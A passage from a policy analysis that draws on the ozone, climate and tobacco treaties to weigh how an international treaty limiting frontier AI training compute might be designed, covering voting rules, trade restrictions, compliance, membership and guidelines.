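| Beijing, 1999 | Lower production for developing countries' basic needs | Bromochloromethane (2002) |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs to end ten years sooner in developing countries | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs (2019) |
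| Quito, 2018 | Small exemptions for the last uses of HCFCs | None |

Just over five years after signing, the parties had replaced a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998 with a complete phase-out by 1996, without any of them having to ratify the new dates. The phase-out exempted essential uses and some production for developing countries.

Adjustments are quicker than amendments but still fairly slow. The London adjustments, adopted on 29 June 1990, entered into force on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The Quito adjustments took a little over seven months (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*), and the five amendments took between 19 and 27 months. Proposals also need six months' notice, so an adjustment takes at least a year from proposal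 to entry into force. The Novichok change to the chemical weapons schedules took about 20 months.

The parties also bargained over the voting rule. In the 1987 text, a two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the largest consumers a near veto. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* shows the change to separate majorities of developing and developed countries, which let developing countries block a proposal as a group. An AI treaty could weight votes by computing power or divide states into groups, but both methods favour the states that lead in AI. If the states with frontier developers formed a group of two, a majority of that group would require both, so either could block a proposal.

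### Why almost every state joined

The protocol could enter into force only when at least eleven states had ratified it and they accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. This meant early members would not have to cut alone. The condition was also more flexible than the nuclear test ban's requirement that 44 named states ratify, because only a state with more than a third of consumption could block the protocol alone. Applying the same formula to AI chips would give the United States a veto, since it hosts well over a third of the world's AI computing power.

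Trade restrictions made it expensive to stay out of the treaty. Parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990, and the London meeting added a ban on exports to non-parties from 1993. In 1991 the parties also listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, that they would no longer import from non-parties. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it fully complied with the treaty's limits.

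The London meeting then extended this pressure to amendments. A state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. A government may therefore decline to ratify an amendment, but it risks losing access to the market. The parties postponed these trade restrictions for HFCs. Under the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016), most of the Kigali Amendment took effect in January 2019, but its trade provisions apply only from 2033. Carbon News counts 164 parties to the amendment, so most states have joined before those provisions apply.

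Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person could delay each cut by ten years. China and India considered this insufficient and stayed out. In London the parties created the Multilateral Fund, to which industrial countries contribute according to the UN scale of payments. It covers the agreed extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory. Industrial and developing countries have balanced representation on its Executive Committee, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes. The fund has received more than $4 billion. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

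The London text also lets a developing country notify the secretariat if it cannot meet its limits because funding or technology has fallen short. The other parties may not then start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the matter.

Negotiators made a narrower concession to the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan already included new CFC plants. A clause let countries add the output of such plants to their 1986 baseline if the plants were under construction or contracted for before the protocol, provided for in national law before 1987, and finished by the end of 1990. An AI treaty might need a similar clause for data centres under construction. Its dates would have to be equally exact, or developers would rush to start new data centres during the talks.

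### What happened when parties fell behind

When governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they could not agree on what to do about violations, so they wrote only that their first meeting would consider a procedure for handling them. They adopted an interim version in 1990 and a permanent one in 1992. A committee of ten parties examines each case, and a state may report itself. The parties can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend the state's rights under the protocol.

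Russia was the hardest early case of noncompliance. In 1995 it admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties supported international funding for its phase-out but asked it to restrict CFC exports. Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000 with money from foreign donors. This approach suits a government that is willing to comply but short of money, though it would do little about one that was secretly training a forbidden model.

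A more worrying breach came to light in 2018. Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, or roughly a quarter, although states reported almost no production. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

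The episode counts in the protocol's favour, but the illegal production had gone on for years before anyone noticed. Scientists detected it by sampling the air, without China's reports or permission, and could locate it only because there were monitoring stations downwind. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing. A secret training run releases no gas that a neighbour could sample, so an AI treaty would have to rely on inspections, chip records and whistleblowers for most of its evidence.

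### How well the ozone layer is recovering

The parties have phased out close to 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol controls. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the amount of these substances over Antarctica has fallen by a third since about 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projects that, if current policies continue, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next in the series, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due in full at the end of the year.

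A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) calculates that the 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole, however, was the largest in a decade and peaked at 10.5 million square miles, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater ozone loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

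The protocol has also slowed climate change, because CFCs and their replacements are strong greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment alone should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the 2022 estimate in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

One definition, that of production, has turned out badly. The 1987 text counted everything a party produced except what it destroyed. In 1990 the parties also excluded feedstock, the chemicals used up in making other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exclusion was based on the assumption that only about 0.5 percent of feedstock would escape. Emissions are higher than expected, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that, together with space debris, they could delay the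 ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Drafters of a compute limit will face many requests for exemptions that look just as harmless, such as for research runs or models that a company uses only internally. They should require developers to report exempt runs too, so that the parties can check whether the assumption behind an exemption still holds.

### Good design or an easy problem?

Some scholars doubt that the protocol's design deserves much credit. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that, before the protocol's limits took effect, many countries had already cut CFC emissions by more than it required. They suggested that the protocol mostly formalized cuts that states were already prepared to make, which would mean that the original treaty had little depth.

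In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett discusses estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency that carrying out the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion. If the country acted alone, it would gain about $1.4 trillion, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. If other countries cut as well, the gain would rise to about $3.6 trillion. On these figures, the United States would benefit from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. A handful of large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

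Barrett nevertheless thinks design mattered, mainly because of the trade restrictions. In an invented example with 21 similar countries, each country's CFC cuts cost it 9 units and bring it 2 units of benefit, for a net cost of 7. Trade in the affected goods is worth 1 unit with each partner, and parties trade these goods only with other parties. If 13 countries have joined, the next one to join gains 13 units of trade with members but loses 7 with non-members, so after the net cost of its cuts it is 1 unit worse off. If 14 have joined, it ends up 1 unit better off, and each further member makes joining more attractive. A high threshold for entry into force helps a treaty start near this tipping point.

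The threat of trade restrictions was believable because the parties had their own reasons to carry it out. Without the restrictions, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, undercutting the parties' industries and undoing their reductions.

The protocol's history offers two rough tests of whether its design or favourable conditions explain its success. China and India had the same ozone layer to protect in 1988 as in 1992, and the main changes in between were the fund and the tougher trade rules, which suggests that design mattered. Methyl bromide suggests that conditions mattered too. The same voting rules, panels and trade measures achieved much less for it than for CFCs, and American strawberry and tomato growers had no equally good substitute. When the phase-out date arrived in 2005, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991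 consumption. Most likely, favourable conditions brought in the main producers, while good design brought in nearly everyone else and let the limits tighten as substitutes improved.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Villalobos and Maas complain that many proposals for AI institutions rest on light analogies, and an ozone-style AI treaty could easily be one of them. The similarity is real for hardware, though, because the supply of advanced chips is probably more concentrated than the supply of CFCs ever was. Scher estimated that about three factories make the main component, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Parties could refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty, which would give most governments that want AI data centres a strong reason to join.

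The refusal would have the least effect on the United States and China, the two most important states. The United States and its allies control much of the supply chain, so nobody could credibly threaten to exclude them. China makes its own chips, though less advanced ones, and has lived with American export controls for years. Access to better chips might persuade China to join, but would also give it the means to break the treaty unless inspectors could track the chips after delivery.

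Trade restrictions would also be hard to extend beyond hardware. The ozone parties considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. Software or a drug design produced with a forbidden model would raise the same problem, because a customs officer cannot tell how it was made.

The lack of a substitute is a more basic difference. A company that stopped making CFCs could sell its old customers another coolant. AI below a compute limit would satisfy many customers, such as hospitals that need help reading scans, but not a government that wants a stronger system than its rival's. Compensation would be difficult for the same reason. The Multilateral Fund could estimate the cost of converting a factory, but nobody can say what a state gives up by not building a more capable AI. An AI fund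 could more realistically offer developing countries computing power and access to permitted models.

The gains from cheating are also far larger. A state that kept using CFCs saved a little money on refrigerators, whereas one that secretly trained a much stronger model might gain a decisive military or economic advantage, or at least believe that it would. The American calculation of 1987 does not apply to AI either, because a state that paused alone would bear all the losses from pausing while its rivals continued towards the same danger.

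AI also develops too fast for the ozone treaties' timetable. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months. Since an adjustment takes at least a year, a developer could learn of a proposed limit, build a data centre and finish a large training run before the limit applied. Over that year, efficiency gains would make the existing limit about three times looser on the older estimate and ten times looser on Ho's best guess.

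Drafters could shorten both six-month periods, because a developer can stop a training run in minutes, whereas chemical companies needed time to replace equipment. Drafters could also bring back the 1987 default, so that a compute limit fell to a third of its level every year unless the parties voted otherwise. If training became three times more efficient each year, the permitted capability would stay constant without any vote. If it became ten times more efficient each year, the limit would still, in effect, loosen about 37-fold over three years, compared with a thousandfold for a fixed limit.

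## Trading depth for membership in the climate treaties

The parties to the ozone treaty got deep cuts from almost every state partly because states that stayed out stood to lose trade. Climate negotiators have never had such a strong threat, because every large economy burns fossil fuels and no group of states could stop trading with the rest. So they have mostly had to choose between asking a little of every state and asking more of a few.

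### Three designs for one problem

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change places light obligations on its 198 parties, a count given in Deccan Herald's *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out*. They must report their emissions and meet regularly, but, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks* notes, the convention does not legally bind them to cut emissions. Industrial states accepted only the aim of returning to their 1990 levels. The United States was well above its 1990 level by 2000 without having broken any legal duty.

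The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set exact, binding emissions limits for developed states for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5 percent below their 1990 levels, but set none for developing states, including China and India. A few months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty on those terms. President Clinton signed it anyway but never asked the Senate for approval, and President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

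The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by industrial states that had produced 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had produced about 36 percent, so once it refused to ratify, Russia alone could block the protocol. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russian entry into the World Trade Organization.

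Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, examined the 36 countries that took part fully. Nine emitted more than their limits and had to buy allowances or credits from other countries through the protocol's flexibility mechanisms. After those purchases, all 36 complied. The 36 do not include Canada, which gave notice of withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit, and left a year later, before anyone could penalise it.

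The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a limit would have been weak. A state that missed its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 percent, in a second period whose limits it could decline to accept. Japan, New Zealand and Russia declined. The second set of limits entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day it expired.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 combines binding procedures with targets that each state chooses for itself. Every five years a party must submit a national plan that goes further than its last one. It must also report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to reach its target. On the final day of the talks, American negotiators noticed a clause under which developed states "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. They got the hosts to change "shall" to "should", because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval.

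| | Convention (1992) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 198 | 192, most of them without limits | 194 |
| Main binding duties | Report emissions, attend to climate policy | Stay below an exact limit | Submit a plan and report on it |
| Share of world emissions from states with those duties | Nearly all | About 24 percent in 2010, for the 36 countries | More than 80 percent |
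| Compliance | Hard to breach | All 36, nine with outside purchases | Many plans late |
| Withdrawals | United States, from February 2027 | Canada, 2012 | United States, 2020 and 2026 |

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Biden rejoined on his first day in office in January 2021, but the country left again on 27 January 2026 (UNFCCC, *United States of America*). The only other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A month after leaving, the American government gave notice that it would also leave the 1992 convention, effective 27 February 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

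The second notice may matter more than the first. A state that leaves the convention also leaves the agreements under it, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains, so a future president would have to re-enter the convention before rejoining the Paris Agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate would have to vote again. The American government did not attend the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, but visiting lawmakers and governors promised that the country would return "with humility", according to Volcovici's *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026).

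### What Paris has achieved

Parties were supposed to submit new plans by February 2025. The UN climate secretariat counted only 64 that had done so by the end of that September. The number had reached 167 by 18 November 2026, according to a draft conference decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Roughly one party in seven had still not submitted a new plan 21 months after the deadline.

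The plans promise modest cuts. Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), an AFP story, describes a UN review of 154 of them, which cover 71 percent of world emissions. If governments carried them out, emissions would fall by 6 percent by 2035, or 9 percent with the targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid. Limiting warming to 2°C would take a 37 percent cut, and limiting it to 1.5°C would take a 60 percent cut. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports a higher estimate from the UN Environment Programme, 11 to 15 percent below 2025 levels, which is still far too little for either goal.

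Defenders of the agreement usually point to temperature projections. The draft decision contrasts the more than 4°C of warming that some projections gave before Paris with about 2.6°C now. This comparison is generous because it sets a high forecast from before the agreement against a future in which governments keep all their promises. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives a fairer comparison, projecting 2.7°C by 2100 under policies in force, down from a projection of about 3.6°C in 2015. It adds that progress has essentially stalled for five years. If governments also met their long-term pledges, warming would reach 2.1°C.

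Emissions are still rising, though more slowly. They grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to UNEP's figures. The University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (2025) reports that carbon intensity, the carbon released per unit of economic output, now falls by 3.1 percent a year, compared with 1.1 percent before the agreement. Emissions have still risen because the economy has grown faster than carbon intensity has fallen.

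It is much harder to say how much of this the agreement caused. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over the same decade, which gave governments other reasons to cut emissions. AEI's *Reassessing the World's Climate Victories* objects that the UN climate secretariat credits the agreement with the whole gap between an old forecast and a new one. Researchers would normally compare members with non-members, but almost every state joined, so Paulin's Princeton undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of the Paris Agreement on Carbon Emissions* (2025), had to use states that had not joined yet as the comparison group.

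The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed opinion instead for *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*. Depending on the group, 52 to 70 percent of respondents agreed that climate policies are stringent, but only 32 to 41 percent thought they would have been without the agreement. Respondents were more confident that the agreement had strengthened targets than that it had lowered emissions. These are opinions rather than measurements, but a stronger effect on targets is plausible, since governments write their targets for the agreement, while emissions also depend on prices, growth and domestic politics.

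### Compliance and depth

Kyoto did better than Paris if judged by compliance alone. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had warned against judging treaties this way. Other scholars had observed that states keep most of their treaties without much enforcement, and concluded that enforcement was rarely necessary. Downs and colleagues replied that states may comply because the treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. States gain more from cheating on a deeper treaty, so a deeper treaty needs a stronger threat of punishment.

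Kyoto's record fits this argument fairly well. Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they were already about a third lower because its industry had shrunk. It could comply without doing anything and still have allowances to sell. Canada, whose limit required a deep cut, withdrew. The evidence on other members is mixed. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler found very little effect on the major emitters in 2017, while Nada Maamoun estimated in 2019 that the protocol had lowered industrial members' emissions by about 7 percent.

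Scott Barrett, whose work on the ozone treaties stressed trade restrictions, explains that punishment is hard to arrange because no world government can force states to stay in a treaty. A treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that no party should gain by leaving it.

A simple model shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose there are ten similar states, and each unit of emissions cut by any of them is worth 1 to every state. Cutting emissions costs a state half the square of the units it cuts, so cutting 1 unit costs 0.5 and cutting 10 units costs 50. A state acting alone would cut 1 unit. If all ten choose what is best for the group, each cuts 10 units and has a net gain of 50. But a state that leaves has a net gain of 81.5, because it cuts only 1 unit while the other nine still cut 9 units each. States continue to gain by leaving until only three members remain, when total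 cuts are 16 units instead of 100.

The model leaves out reputation, side payments and trade, any of which can hold a larger group together. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus examined trade and found that without penalties for outsiders, no stable group made more than minimal cuts. With a small tariff on all imports from outsiders, a large group could be stable and make much deeper cuts.

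### Ten states and two treaties

Drafters who have no such penalty can compare a broad treaty with a deep one by multiplying the number of members by the cut each must make. If ten equal states join a treaty and each cuts emissions by 5 units, the total cut is 50 units. If only four of them join a stricter treaty that requires cuts of 20 units each, the total is 80.

The deep treaty's advantage shrinks if emissions rise in the states outside it. Factories may move to states without limits, and fuel becomes cheaper there when members buy less of it. If each of the six outsiders adds 10 units, the deep treaty's net saving falls from 80 units to 20. If each adds 5, the net saving is 50, the same as the other treaty's.

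Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that the Kyoto Protocol had cut emissions inside the committed countries by about 7 percent. But the emissions caused by what those countries consumed had not fallen, because they imported more goods.

Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that drafters often do not have to choose between breadth and depth. The trade-off arises when every member must meet the same standard, because admitting a less ambitious state lowers the standard for everyone. If members can accept different duties, the four keen states can still cut 20 units each while the other six cut 5 each, for a total of 110, which is more than either treaty achieves.

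The climate treaties suggest two limits to giving states different duties. The Kyoto Protocol did this, and the US Senate objected to the difference because American companies compete with Chinese ones. The Paris Agreement let each state write its own duty, and almost every state joined, but their plans fall far short of the common goal. Different duties probably work best when states bargain over them together, so that each can make its offer depend on the others'.

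### When one outsider is enough

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a treaty that covers 80 percent of emissions can achieve most of what a universal treaty would. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets raised projected warming by only 0.06 to 0.07°C. *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?* puts the effect at 0.1°C if the United States continues on current trends, which lowers the chance of staying below 2°C from 34 to 27 percent. That is a serious loss, but the agreement still has a purpose without the United States.

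Other problems can remain unsolved because of a single country. The campaign against smallpox could not succeed while the virus still circulated in even one country. Supporters of an AI treaty worry most about a similar danger, that one capable state outside the treaty could build a system that harms everyone.

Suppose that three of ten states can build frontier models. Each of those three has a 20 percent chance of creating a catastrophic system over the next few years unless it joins a treaty, and all members comply.

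- If only the seven other states join, the risk is about 49 percent, the same as with no treaty.
- If nine states join and one capable state stays out, the risk is 20 percent.
- If only the three capable states join, the risk is zero for as long as nobody else catches up.

On these assumptions, three well-chosen members are worth more than nine. This also gives each capable state considerable bargaining power. Russia could win concessions for ratifying Kyoto once the protocol needed its share of emissions to enter into force. In an AI treaty, every state with frontier developers would be in that position from the start.

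The third case depends on how long the outsiders stay behind. If training became ten times more efficient each year, a state with a hundredth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current training runs in about two years. At the older estimate of three times a year, it could do so in just over four years. A treaty that begins with the right three members may therefore need a fourth before its first review.

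Some AI harms are cumulative, however. The total harm from fraud, cyberattacks and accidents involving ordinary models depends on how many people use the models and how carefully. A broad treaty with modest duties could be useful against these harms even if a major state stayed out. Drafters should therefore decide which danger a clause addresses before they decide which states have to accept it.

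### A core, a club or everyone

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI development with only two signatories. The United States had about 75 percent of the AI supercomputing capacity in a 2025 Epoch AI dataset, and China had about 15 percent. Two governments can also negotiate exact terms and revise them faster than 190 can. Before Trump and Xi's September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. At the summit, the two leaders settled for an incident channel.

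Other states would have good reason to distrust a two-state core. The leaders in AI would be setting limits for everyone else, perhaps at a level that preserved their own lead. Governments left out of the bargain might welcome companies that wanted to escape it. The United States can partly prevent this by controlling where its chips go, but then outsiders would experience the treaty mainly as an export ban.

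Finke considers a wider group, NATO's members and China, and expects them to press other states to sign. Finke also suggests that if an outsider gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI, parties might invoke the rule that lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. That rule is a weak basis for leaving because it covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone drafting a treaty for a limited group would foresee that an outsider might catch up. The treaty would therefore need its own clause for that event.

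A club could admit countries based on what they contribute to AI development, such as frontier developers, large data centres or part of the chip supply chain. It would include the Netherlands and Japan for their chipmaking equipment and South Korea for its memory chips. Members could then reserve advanced chips for each other, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-parties.

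Taiwan would be an important member of an AI club because it makes most of the world's advanced processors, but admitting it would be awkward because China does not recognise it as a state. The World Trade Organization got around this in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". An AI club could do the same, though China might resist this more strongly in a security treaty than in a commercial one.

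Clubs also cause resentment. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon released in making goods such as steel and cement, a measure similar to Nordhaus's tariff. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that many developing countries complained at COP31 about the effects of such measures. Poorer states would probably object to a club that withheld chips, unless joining also gave them access to computing power or permitted models.

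A universal treaty would be the most legitimate of the three and would leave companies the fewest places to go to avoid its rules. Its weakness is that decisions are hard to reach. The climate parties never adopted voting rules, so they work by consensus, and Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that they failed to agree on their main political text at COP31. Chatterjee and Kung blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) attributes the failure to a small group that blocked such language, and says a larger group then refused a text without it. Parties also failed to agree on guidance about what national plans should contain, eleven years after the Paris Agreement. If every member of an AI treaty could block a new compute limit in this way, the existing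 limit would soon be useless.

The most promising approach is probably to start with the capable states and expand. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in later work that a group can sustain deeper cooperation if it begins with the states most willing to cooperate and admits others over time. For AI, the United States and China would have to be among the first members whether or not they were the most willing. They could accept inspections and exact training limits, chip-producing states could join early to control supply, and everyone else could agree only to register large data centres and host no forbidden training. This would follow Gilligan's idea of giving members different duties, but later members would need a say in revising the limits if they were to see them as more than the leaders' terms.

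The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew in roughly this way. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it, and states without nuclear weapons joined in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. It now has about 190 parties, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons. A climate treaty could still achieve most of its aims without four such countries, but a ban on superintelligence might fail if even one stayed out or withdrew.

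## Leaving detail to guidelines and national law in the tobacco treaty

Almost every state has joined the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), which governments adopted in May 2003. Tobaccolabels.ca's *Global Tobacco Labelling Laws* counts 183 parties in November 2025. The United States signed the convention in 2004 but has never ratified it. The convention is probably popular in part because national law qualifies many of its strictest duties and non-binding guidelines supply much of the detail.

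### Exact duties with exits

Article 11, on packaging, combines a duty and a recommendation in one sentence. As quoted in Cancer Council Victoria's *Chapter 12 Tobacco products* (2019), health warnings "should be 50% or more" of a packet's main display areas but "shall be no less than 30%". A government that requires 30 percent meets its legal duty but has visibly chosen the minimum.

Other articles vary widely in how exact they are and how easily a government can avoid them. The table summarizes five from the treaty text in WHO (2003).

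| Article | What parties must do | Deadline | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | Protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests | None | In accordance with national law |
| 6 | Take account of health aims in tax policy ("should") | None | Parties keep their sovereign right to set taxes |
| 8 | Protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places | None | Binding only where the national government has jurisdiction |
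| 11 | Require health warnings on packets | Three years | In accordance with national law |
| 13 | Ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship | Five years | Restrictions are enough if the constitution rules out a ban |

Taxes reduce smoking more than any other single measure, yet Article 6, which covers them, has the weakest wording of the five. The drafters asked for little because governments guard their power to tax.

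Article 7 requires the conference of the parties to propose guidelines for Articles 8 to 13. The parties adopted their first guidelines, on smoke-free places, in 2007. They added guidelines on packaging, advertising and industry influence in 2008 and on taxes in 2014, and no parliament had to ratify any of these guidelines.

### From Article 11 to an Australian packet

The rule on packaging became stricter and more exact in three steps:

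1. The treaty text of 2003 requires warnings on at least 30 percent of the main display areas and recommends 50 percent.
2. The guidelines of 2008 advise parties to consider going above 50 percent and to cover as much of the packet as they can, because larger warnings work better. They also suggest plain packaging, which means removing logos, brand colours and promotional images. The treaty text never mentions this.
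3. Australia's Tobacco Plain Packaging Act of 2011 made every packet the same drab brown, with the brand name in a standard typeface. Separate rules put warnings on 75 percent of the front and 90 percent of the back.

The guidelines are not binding, unlike the treaty and the Australian law. But one of the law's stated aims is to give effect to Australia's obligations under the treaty, so the government presented a policy from the guidelines as a way to meet a treaty duty. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Plain Packaging and the WHO FCTC* makes the same connection.

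### How the guidelines gained force in court

In 2012 the High Court of Australia rejected a challenge to the Australian law by tobacco companies, which claimed that the government had taken their trademarks without compensation. Philip Morris also challenged the law in arbitration under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. The arbitrators dismissed the claim in 2015 without ruling on plain packaging, because the company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary when it could already foresee the dispute.

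Several states brought a third challenge at the World Trade Organization, and a panel ruled for Australia in 2018. The panel declined to treat the guidelines as an international standard for plain packaging, a status that would have given Australia a legal presumption in its favour, but it cited them to support its view that the law was justified. Australia also won the final appeal in 2020.

The guidelines mattered more in Uruguay's case. Uruguay required warnings on 80 percent of the front and back of each packet and allowed only one version of each brand, so a company could no longer sell a "light" version beside the ordinary one. Philip Morris claimed compensation under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay, and lost in 2016. The arbitrators held that Uruguay did not need to do its own studies, because the convention and its guidelines already supplied the evidence. One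 arbitrator dissented on the single-version rule, which the convention does not require.

This help is valuable to a small state that wants to regulate a large company. A government that required safety tests of AI models might face similar claims from foreign developers, and with agreed guidelines it would not have to prove by itself that the tests were justified. But the packaging rulings came slowly and only protected governments that had already acted. New Zealand announced plain packaging in 2013, then waited more than three years to pass its law while the Australian disputes continued.

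### Keeping the industry out of the rules

Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their policies from the tobacco industry but does not explain how. The 2008 guidelines provide that detail, starting from the principle that the industry's interests cannot be reconciled with those of public health. They advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and to make those meetings transparent. They also advise officials to refuse partnerships with the industry and laws it has drafted, and to treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others.

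Bialous (2019) reports that tobacco companies argue that the guidelines do not ban contact with them, and that they criticise their exclusion from treaty meetings as a lack of transparency. When the parties met in Geneva in October 2018, Philip Morris International hosted its own event promoting the science behind its new products.

China is a more difficult case because the state owns most of its tobacco industry and earns money from smoking. Officials from the state tobacco monopoly have sat in China's delegation to the treaty's meetings. A government that owned shares in an AI developer, or relied on one for military systems, would have a similar conflict of interest when helping to write safety standards.

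A ban on most contact with the industry would work badly for AI. Health officials did not need cigarette makers to tell them that smoking kills, because independent scientists had shown it from medical records and surveys. But a few companies hold much of the knowledge about how frontier models are trained and how they fail, so a commission that refused to speak to them would struggle to write a usable test.

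Drafters could instead separate giving evidence from making decisions. Developers would have to hand over test results and answer the commission's questions, and the commission would publish their submissions except for dangerous details. Developers would have no vote on the standard or on whether a model had met it. Commission members would have to sell any shares in developers and, after leaving, wait, say, two years before working for one. However, many of the best-qualified people hold such shares and might refuse to serve.

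The convention's later protocol on illicit trade forbids parties to delegate their duties under it to the tobacco industry. The same rule in an AI treaty would stop a government from meeting its duty to test a model by accepting the developer's own report.

### Did the treaty reduce smoking?

There is good evidence that the policies in the convention work. *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) covers taxes, smoking bans, warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting in 126 countries. It compares how many of these five measures each country raised to WHO's highest level between 2007 and 2014 with the change in the country's smoking rate from 2005 to 2015. Each additional measure was associated with a fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 after adjusting for region, income and membership of the convention.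 The average smoking rate fell from 24.7 to 22.2 percent.

By 2014 only one of the 126 countries had all five measures at the highest level, and 51 had none. *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence* (Flor, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the world would have had about 100 million fewer smokers if 155 countries had adopted the strictest bans and warnings and a high minimum price in 2009.

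A country could adopt all these policies without a treaty, so the studies do not show what the convention itself achieved. *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) provides some evidence linking the convention to the policies. Countries that ratified earlier were more likely to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings by 2018 or 2019, even after adjusting for income, state capacity and earlier policies.

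Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, tested the treaty's effect on smoking. They collected data on cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which account for over 95 percent of the world's consumption. They first extended the trend from before 2003 and checked whether consumption fell faster than that trend afterward. They also predicted each country's consumption from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. Neither method showed a significant change in the global trend.

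This does not prove that the treaty had no effect, because the model's predictions were too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit. In 2008 actual consumption was 150 cigarettes per adult above the prediction, but any gap up to 364 would have been within the model's 95 percent range.

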